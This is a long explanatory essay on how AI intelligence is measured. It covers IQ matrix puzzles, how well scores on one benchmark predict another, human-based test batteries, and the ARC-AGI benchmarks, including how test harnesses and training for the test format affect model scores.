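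A second experiment tested prediction directly. Kearns left out one task, estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, and worked out how those abilities related to the missing task in the weakest 80% of models. The last step was to predict how the strongest 20% would do on it. Kearns repeated this for every task and compared three methods:

| Prediction based on | Average squared error for the strongest models |
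|---|---|
| Kearns's abilities, which take size into account | 1.16 |
| An earlier method that summarises the scores without using size | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 3.56 |

The new method did better than the earlier one on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error could easily be due to chance. However, both methods had smaller errors than predictions from model size alone on all 19 tasks, so scores on other tasks contain useful information that a model's size doesn't. This supports giving models several tests to predict how they will do on a new one. It doesn't show that a matrix test alone would work, since the predictions used 18 varied tasks and none of them was a matrix test.

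### Thousands of models, but few independent cases

Many of the models in these studies are variants of a few originals, so the number of distinct models is smaller than the total count. The 4,576 models on the leaderboard that Kearns used had only 64 different designs.

Suppose one company releases a model that is good at both chess and French, and another releases one that is bad at both. If hobbyists make 100 slightly different versions of each, the 200 models' chess and French scores will correlate almost perfectly. But this would be evidence from only two cases, and it could be a coincidence that the first company's model was good at both.

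Ilić and Gignac tried to address this problem by removing near-duplicates, models that had disappeared from the website, and models with the same size and similar names. This reduced their sample from 3,862 models to 591. The results hardly changed when they used 1,599 or 2,415 models, which is reassuring, but two models with quite different names can still descend from the same original.

Even models from rival companies aren't independent the way people in a norm group are. Krakauer points out that developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, train on overlapping internet text, and aim for high scores on the same known benchmarks. Scores on different tests will therefore correlate strongly in a mix of old and new models, because the old ones score poorly on all of them. Comparing models of similar age and size would be a better test of whether matrix scores predict anything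 more than how recent a model is.

### A solved conjecture and a low game score

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had an IQ of 136 on Tracking AI's unpublished puzzles. It had also proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing claim that if a network stays connected when any one link is removed, some collection of closed loops uses every link exactly twice. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games without instructions.

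A person who could prove the conjecture would probably manage the games. Predicting the model's mathematics from its game score, or its play from its matrix score, would have given badly wrong results. But much of the low score was due to the harness, the software around the model, which discarded its earlier reasoning after every move. OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The July result is therefore weak evidence that models can have mathematical ability without puzzle-solving ability, and better evidence that a test can fail to predict other abilities because of how testers run it.

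### The same IQ, different results on simple questions

Humanity's First Exam, the test of simple questions by Kelly and colleagues at Google, gives a clearer case. Its strictest score counts a group of four similar versions of a question only if the model answers all four correctly on each of four attempts, for 16 right answers in total. None of the 18 models did this for every group, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, did it for 92.4% of groups.

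Two of the other models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had the same perfect IQ score of 151 on Tracking AI's public test in September 2026. Their results on the simple questions were very different:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, counted one at a time | 96.8% | 85.7% |
| Groups with all 16 answers right | 83.4% | 49.7% |
| Reasoning and language groups | 88.9% | 81.5% |
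| Mathematics and rule-following groups | 92.5% | 70.8% |
| Spatial groups | 84.0% | 33.4% |
| Vision groups | 73.9% | 30.5% |

Refusals and answers cut off for length explain only about five points of the overall gap. The two models were closest on reasoning and language, where the difference could be due to chance, and furthest apart on spatial and visual questions. This pattern is roughly what would appear if the puzzles measured some kind of reasoning but little visual ability. GPT-6 Astra received the puzzles as pictures, and the explanation fits better if Claude Fable 5.1 received them as text.

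The comparison also shows that puzzle scores help little in choosing between the best models, because those models all score close to 151 and so barely differ. The scores might still predict other abilities quite well across the full range of models, from the weakest to the strongest.

People who can answer hard questions can usually answer easy ones too, but Kelly and colleagues found that it is risky to assume the same of models. Across 19 kinds of question, the ones people found harder tended to be easier for models, with a correlation of −0.64. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Models had much more trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. The size of this reversal is uncertain because people and models answered partly different sets of questions. The researchers had also kept only questions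 that at least one model from an earlier group had failed.

Choosing questions in this way also makes models look worse than they would on ordinary simple questions. People make mistakes too, and answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly even after the researchers removed those that fewer than three in four people could solve. If people had the same independent chance of success on each version, they would get all four right only 68% of the time (0.908⁴) with one attempt at each. The researchers didn't test people on repeated attempts or on the other versions, so their results can't show that the best models are less reliable than people.

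A model's mistakes were also hard to predict from its other answers, because failing one version of a question made it only slightly more likely to fail the others. When one of the 12 best models failed any of a question's four versions, it usually got the other three right every time. This suggests that it had the ability but didn't use it consistently. To find out how often a model will make mistakes in a particular job, someone has to test it on many examples of that job.

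### Test batteries based on human abilities

One answer to these problems is to replace the single puzzle score with a battery of tests that covers many abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) bases such a battery on CHC theory. According to Krakauer's summary, the paper defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

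The most obvious fault of an IQ score from 35 matrix puzzles is that it leaves out most of what people mean by intelligence. A battery of different tests fixes this and can also reveal uneven abilities. A model that is excellent at mathematics but can't count mugs would score high on one part and low on another, and a buyer could look at the part closest to the job.

The total can still hide uneven abilities, as a single IQ score does. If ten abilities count equally, a model with 90% on nine of them and 0% on memory gets 81%, the same as a model with 81% on everything. The first model might be useless for a job that lasts several days.

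It is also unclear whether human abilities are the right categories for models. When Ilić and Gignac tried to fit four CHC abilities to their 12 tests, the calculation gave negative variances, which are impossible. Their tests of fluid reasoning were poor, so better tests might give a better fit. Until someone shows this, scores on a battery's "reasoning" section may not predict performance on other reasoning tasks in models as they do in people.

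*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes much further, arguing that any general factor in models has nothing in common with human g. It attributes the factor to training data, model design, the wording of prompts and how models split up text. Those may well be among the causes, but listing them doesn't prove that people and models share none. The paper also finds it suspicious that eight models all got perfect scores on a 50-item knowledge test, and puts the probability of this at about 1 in 10^120. That calculation assumes that each answer had an independent 50% chance of being right. Models that know the answers will all get perfect scores, so the result shows only that the test was too easy to tell them apart.

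Adapting a human test for AI models can also change what it measures. In the search task that Haznitrama and colleagues used to study working memory, people scored 0.90 out of 1 when they had to remember where they had looked, and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves. Models always get the earlier moves in their input. The researchers acknowledge that models therefore don't need to hold the information in memory, only to use it. If the result is still labelled "working memory", a reader could wrongly expect the model to remember what it did yesterday.

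Each test in a battery can have most of the same faults as a single puzzle test. A model may have trained on the items, the answer options may reveal the answer, and the human scale may not apply to models. Using more tests helps if each has different faults, because a shortcut on one is unlikely to raise the scores on all the others. It helps much less if developers train on the whole battery. The makers of a battery could check how well it predicts other results as Kearns did, by estimating models' abilities from most of the tests and predicting their results on one left out, ideally one new to the models.

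## The ARC puzzles, designed to compare machines with people

François Chollet designed the ARC grid puzzles to compare machines with people, whereas psychologists wrote IQ puzzles to compare people with each other. He also tried to avoid several faults of IQ items. The first set came out in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. It is now called ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) because the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs yearly contests on the puzzles, has since released ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3.

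### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet objected to judging a machine's intelligence by its skill at a task, because developers can produce that skill by writing their own knowledge of the task into a program or training it on a vast number of examples. A chess program may beat every grandmaster and still be unable to learn draughts. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that intelligence is "a process" and skill is its output.

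Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, the definition is:

intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

The terms have these meanings:

- Skill reached is how well the system does the task after practice.
- Difficulty of generalising is how much of the solution the practice did not supply.
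- Prior knowledge is how much of the solution the system had before it started.
- Experience is how much useful information it received during practice.

Suppose three systems reach the same skill, 0.8, on a task whose difficulty of generalising is 0.5. These made-up numbers show how the formula treats them:

| System | Prior knowledge | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
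| System with a lot of practice | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| System with the method built in | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A test of skill would rank all three equally. The formula puts the quick learner first because it did more with less.

Nobody can calculate the quantities in Chollet's definition for a real model, because they depend on the length of the shortest computer program that would solve the task, and there is no general way to find that program. The definition works better as a guide to designing tests.

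*On a measure of intelligence* questions whether efficient learning covers everything people mean by "intelligence", though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. If intelligence were only efficient learning, an experienced doctor who diagnoses rare diseases but learns new software slowly would get little credit for the diagnoses, although most people would call the doctor intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more practical concern, that a test built around one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class rather than general intelligence. Matrix puzzles have the same gap between narrow and wide reasoning.

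### What an ARC score leaves out

An ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 score is the share of puzzles a system solves. Each puzzle shows a few example pairs, so all solvers get the same experience with it. But the score doesn't account for what a solver knew beforehand. For a language model, that includes all its training data, which may contain thousands of similar puzzles. So the test measures the numerator of Chollet's formula much better than the denominator.

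ARC Prize accounts for efficiency mainly by publishing the cost per puzzle next to the score. The cost matters because *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. But cost is a poor measure of a system's prior knowledge and experience. A model can solve a puzzle for a few cents because its developer spent millions training it, and the cost per puzzle doesn't include that spending.

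ARC also doesn't test whether a solver keeps a skill. As Beger and colleagues point out, "skill acquisition" in ARC refers to finding the rule within one puzzle, not to learning over time. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tested learning over time by giving agents a stream of puzzles and letting them store what they learned. On puzzles it had seen before, an agent using the model Kimi K3.1 Pro needed about 37% less effort on ARC-AGI-2 than with its memory wiped, and 13% less on ARC-AGI-3. Its memory didn't reduce the effort it needed on new puzzles in either test. A person who has done a hundred grid puzzles would probably be at least a little quicker on the next one.

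### How ARC avoids the faults of IQ items

| Fault of many IQ items | What ARC does instead |
|---|---|
| Answer options can give the answer away | The solver has to produce the whole output grid |
| The items are online | The scores that count come from unpublished puzzles |
| Nobody states what knowledge the items require | The puzzles use only "core knowledge", such as movement, counting, and same and different |
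| The norm group may be unknown or unsuitable | ARC Prize tests people on the puzzles themselves |
| The same few rules keep coming back | Every puzzle has its own rule |

The rule about core knowledge is meant to make the comparison between people and machines fair, since nearly everyone can count and tell shapes apart. It works less well for machines, because a model that receives a grid as rows of digits may never have had to follow a moving object, as people do from infancy.

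The last row of the table is also only partly true, because although every rule may be new, the rules combine a limited set of concepts. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, says that every concept needed for ARC-AGI-1's public test puzzles also appears in its training puzzles. A solver can therefore learn the concepts without seeing the test.

ARC Prize keeps two sets of unpublished puzzles. It runs contest entries offline on the private set, so those puzzles can't leak to the entrants. It tests commercial models on the semi-private set, because those puzzles have to pass through the computers of the company that runs the model.

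### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

For years, ARC-AGI-1 seemed to show that language models could not do this kind of reasoning. Between 2020 and early 2024, developers made their basic models more than 10,000 times larger, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), but the best scores stayed around 34%. If training on more text were enough to solve the puzzles, scores would probably have risen further. They then rose quickly, helped by methods that adapt to each puzzle and later by reasoning models.

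ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025. Case and Danger write in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that the benchmark left out puzzles a program could solve by brute force, and that most of its puzzles combine two or more rules. A simple puzzle might require mirroring a shape, while a harder one might require mirroring it and then recolouring it according to how many holes it has.

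The new version also has a clearer human standard. ARC Prize (2025) reported at the launch that every puzzle had been solved by at least two people within two attempts. The median attempt took 2.3 minutes. Meeting this standard shows that the puzzles are fair, but it doesn't mean that an average person would score 100%, since a puzzle that only two out of ten people solved would also meet it.

| Date | System | Puzzles | Score |
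|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner | ARC-AGI-1, private | 20% |
| Early 2024 | Best system | ARC-AGI-1 | About 34% |
| Late 2024 | Best contest entry | ARC-AGI-1, private | 55.5% |
| 2026 | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC-AGI-1, 400 of the original puzzles | 84–89% |
| November 2025 | Contest winner | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24.03% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 with software by the company Poetiq | ARC-AGI-2, public | 75% |
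| December 2026 | Contest winner | ARC-AGI-2, private | 91.25% |

The last winner is Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the contest's grand prize. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that Chen's score of 91.25% comes from the hidden puzzles. With about 120 puzzles, luck could move a score like this by around five points either way, so it can't explain the much larger rise from 24%.

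The rise is less sudden than it looks, though. Contest entries must run offline on limited hardware. Commercial models have no such limits, and Poetiq's result with them came a year earlier. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) describes that result as well beyond human level. Poetiq spent just under $8 per puzzle, while the 2025 contest winner spent $0.20. Part of the 2026 rise probably came from models small enough for the contest catching up with the previous year's commercial ones.

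### How leading entries solve the puzzles

Many strong systems write a short computer program to turn inputs into outputs, rather than drawing the answer directly. They test the program on the examples. If it produces the wrong grid for one of them, its rule must be wrong, and the system can try again before answering.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry of this type that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. It works as follows:

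1. Several copies of a language model work on the same puzzle separately, so that one copy's mistake doesn't mislead the others.
2. Each copy writes programs and runs them on the example pairs.
3. Another agent, called a refiner, inspects the solutions and revises the proposed output grids.

The language model is Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which anyone can download. It has 176 billion parameters, too many for the four modest graphics cards the contest allowed, so Frieder removed some parts of the model and stored others with three bits per number. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices rather than one decisive trick.

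ARC Prize calls this cycle of proposing, checking and correcting a refinement loop, and in its account of the 2025 contest it even says that "refinement is intelligence" (ARC Prize, 2025). People often solve problems this way, like the student in the study by Carpenter and colleagues who kept looking back at neighbouring cells. But the loop only works if there is something to check against. Every ARC puzzle comes with correct examples, while someone drafting a contract or planning a trip usually has no finished examples that follow exactly the same hidden rule.

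A program can also pass the check by accident, like Claude's rule about the second smallest number in the ConceptARC study. Comparing several programs helps, because programs that pass by different accidents should rarely give the same answer.

### Small networks trained only on grid puzzles

A system doesn't need to know any language to solve some of these puzzles. Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card, for 67 cents, and it solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1's public test puzzles. The method is simple to describe:

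1. Write every pair of grids as a sequence of symbols.
2. Train the network to continue these sequences. The training uses the practice puzzles and also the example pairs of the test puzzles, but not the test answers.
3. Give each puzzle its own label, whose meaning the network learns, so that it can keep the rules apart.
4. Give the network a test input with its puzzle's label and let it write the output.

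The same network solved only 7% of ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles combine rules. In 2025, ARC Prize gave its top paper award to *Less is More: Recursive Reasoning with Tiny Networks*, which describes a network with about 7 million parameters. Vakde's network matched that network's score on the first version of ARC. By December 2026, a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The winning entry of 2025 scored 24% on the private puzzles.

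Case and Danger used no neural network at all. Their system, AlexNot, searches for a short program that fits the examples, starting from hand-written detectors for patterns such as symmetry. It solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public test puzzles with about 30 seconds of ordinary computing per puzzle. Combined with the 2025 winner's network, it reached 31.53% on the leaderboard, so the two methods evidently solve partly different puzzles.

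These systems look rather good by Chollet's definition, because they have no knowledge beyond grids and still solve puzzles with rules they have never seen. But none of them can do anything else, so a score of 35% on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't require general ability. Sanghi's program showed that an average IQ score doesn't require it either. The argument can't be extended to 91%, since no small network has come near that score, though it would be rash to assume that none ever will, because small networks went from about 7% to 36% within about a year.

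### ARC-AGI-3, games without instructions

In March 2026, ARC Prize replaced the single puzzle with a game. ARC Prize (2026) announced a contest for programs that play such games, alongside its contest for the older puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, but gets no instructions on what the actions do or how to win. For example, a player might find out that one key moves a square, that touching a cross turns the square into a triangle, and that the level ends when the triangle reaches a matching outline. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

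The games are meant to test four skills that the older puzzles barely measure: exploring, building a model of how the game works, working out the goal, and planning. Players have to gather information by deciding which experiment to try next, whereas a grid puzzle gives the solver all the useful information at once.

The scoring also puts more weight on efficiency. For each level, it compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people needed the first time they played. A score of 100% means the system finished every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human standard. Later levels count for more, so in a game with six levels weighted from one to six, a system that masters only the first gets at most 1/21 of the points, or about 5%. Counting actions is closer to Chollet's definition than counting solved puzzles, because a player's actions are its experience with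 the game. The score still doesn't account for prior knowledge.

People can finish all the games, but OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public ones. It would therefore be badly wrong to treat 100% as the average human score and report that a model with 40% has less than half of human ability.

Every leading model scored below 1% at the launch, The Decoder reported, though models had nearly mastered both earlier versions by then. ARC Prize then studied 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and attributed the models' failures to three recurring reasoning errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

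### The two settings OpenAI changed

OpenAI found another cause in July 2026. The harness used for GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% score discarded the model's reasoning after every move, including its plans and guesses, but kept a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

OpenAI changed two settings so that the model's reasoning was kept from one move to the next and a history that grew too long was replaced with a summary, which is called compaction. With both changes, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. It spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to work out the game again.

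The explanation is convincing, even though OpenAI has an interest in a higher score. A person who forgot every thought after each chess move would play terribly, but that wouldn't show that they couldn't reason. The result also weakens ARC Prize's earlier diagnosis of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Some of their errors may have been reasoning errors, but a model that couldn't remember its own hypotheses would make many of the same ones.

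In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The other, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between moves and uses compaction. The table adds the results that Faisal reported in December:

| Model | Games | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
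| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC Prize's December results | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | ARC Prize's December results | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | ARC Prize's December results | 81.2% | Not reported |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize noticed that the model turned the games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them.

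With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored higher when it thought longer before each move, rising from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% regardless of effort. The full test also cost less with the adapter at each of these settings, for example $19,285 instead of $48,090 at medium effort. This fits OpenAI's explanation, because a model that can't remember its reasoning has to spend effort reconstructing it.

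### The model or the model with its software

The title of Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) is only partly right. The harness accounts for the difference between GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9%, since the model was the same. But the model clearly matters a great deal too, because a harness can't play a game by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with its reasoning kept, while GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% without it, although the games and some details of the harnesses differed between those two tests.

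It helps to ask what a harness adds. The provider adapter gives a model back its own earlier thoughts. Other harnesses supply a method. Schema, a harness by Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, makes the model play like a physicist:

1. Decide which parts of the picture are objects and which of their properties matter.
2. Write the rules of the game as a program.
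3. Check the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and correct it where they fail.
4. Plan the next moves by trying them out in the program.

With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it at higher effort and kept the better result, which raises the score somewhat. They could also study the 25 public games while developing Schema. Even so, the same model went from failing most of the games to playing nearly all of them well.

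This is strong evidence that GPT-5.6 could find the rules of a game. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model would think of experimenting like a physicist without being told, because people supplied that idea. In Chollet's terms, the method is prior knowledge, and a system that starts with more of it should get less credit for the same skill, but the published score isn't adjusted for this.

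Memory is a harder case. ARC Prize's four abilities do not include deciding what to write down, so a harness that makes a model choose its notes adds a demand the games were not designed to test, which is a good reason to prefer the adapter. But each adapter comes from the model's own developer, and scores with different adapters compare combinations of model and software. The standard harness is the same for every model, but it isn't neutral, because some models may have trained with their reasoning kept and others may be better at taking notes. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by almost 11 points under the standard harness, but that is weak evidence of which would win if each had its usual memory.

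A company will use a model with software, so the combined score is more useful to it. Someone comparing the reasoning of two models should look at both columns. Researchers are still finding better ways to handle memory. The first prize for papers in 2026 went to a method by Alexis Fox and colleagues that stores everything the model saw and did and lets the model search that record with code.

Besides memory, the games may place an extra demand on perception. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, decides the scores. A model that gets a frame as text has to pick out the objects among 4,096 numbers, while a person sees them at once. The paper also separates contest results from scores on public games, which news reports easily mix up. A contest entry gets one graphics card and nine hours, has no internet access, and plays unpublished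 games. Many of the very high scores come from public games with unlimited time. The best contest entry, by Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% in December 2026, so the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 is still unclaimed.

### Ability or training for the format

There is evidence for two explanations of the rise in scores. Machines may have become better at finding new rules, or developers may have trained them on grids and games until the format became familiar.

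In 2025, ARC Prize found a sign that a model had been trained on the format. The prompts gave the grids as digits without mentioning colours, but the model's working used the correct colour for each digit. It could hardly have guessed these, so it had evidently seen ARC puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this as a new form of contamination, in which a model has learned about the test without having seen the hidden items. Beger and colleagues showed that replacing the digits with symbols also lowered GPT-5.2's score on ARC-AGI-1. Frieder's contest entry used training on its own recorded attempts at such tasks. The contests themselves also encourage specialisation, with 8,466 teams submitting 98,208 entries in 2026, more than six times as many as the year before.

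The ARC-AGI-3 launch results look like further evidence that the models tested lacked a general ability to learn new tasks, though the evidence is weaker now than it was in March. Models that did very well on grid puzzles scored almost nothing on the games, where a general ability should have carried over. But nobody had yet tested those models with their reasoning kept between moves, and GPT-5.6's results suggest that some of them might have done much better that way.

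Training for the format can't fully explain these results. It can teach a model to look for objects, symmetries and counters, but not the rule of a hidden puzzle or the goal of a hidden game. GPT-6 Astra had to discover those, and it did so in fewer actions than most people. Schema raised the scores of existing models without changing their parameters, so the gain can't have come from more training. ARC Prize's organisers also point to the year's AI proofs in mathematics, including one of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. They think the proofs and the games both require finding a goal, planning, remembering and exploring. Whether or not that comparison holds, practice with coloured grids is not a plausible explanation for the proofs.

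The best systems can therefore find unfamiliar rules in small abstract worlds and use them, which is reasoning in the narrow sense. The evidence that they meet ARC Prize's own definition of AGI is much weaker. Under that definition, a system must be able to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A system could score perfectly on the games and still need vastly more prior training than a person, gain nothing from old puzzles when it meets a new one, or learn slowly in settings where an action can't be tried twice.

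The most useful evidence would come from a format that no developer has had time to prepare for. Testers could run models that already exist when it is released, with their memory intact, and compare their scores with those of later models. If the later models scored much higher but were otherwise hardly better, that would suggest they had been trained for the format.

### What ARC-AGI-4 concedes

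ARC Prize may soon provide such a format. Faisal reports that it is developing ARC-AGI-4 for the first quarter of 2027 to target what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas instead of known ones.

The plan implies that a system can reach 100% on the existing tests and still lack something important. ARC Prize had never claimed otherwise. When it launched ARC-AGI-2, it said that AGI would arrive once nobody could find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so it already expected to need new tests. Case and Danger likewise describe the original ARC as a check for a bare minimum of fluid intelligence. News reports therefore misread the test if they treat a perfect score as proof of AGI or the next version as an excuse.

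But this approach is open to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's objection to tests that come to consist of whatever tasks machines still fail. A low score on the newest version can show that a gap between machines and people exists, but not how large it is across everything people do. Scores on different versions also aren't on the same scale, so nobody can say whether going from 24% to 91% on ARC-AGI-2 was a bigger advance than going from under 1% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

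Invention may also be difficult to fit into ARC's design. The earlier puzzles were good for comparing machines with people because most people could solve most of them in a few minutes, and a program could check the answers. Few people can come up with a truly new idea on demand. If ARC-AGI-4 requires ideas that only exceptional people have, it will no longer test something easy for humans. If it requires only small inventions that anyone can manage, its makers will have to show that a solver couldn't produce them by combining familiar ideas, which is how people arrive at many of their inventions too.
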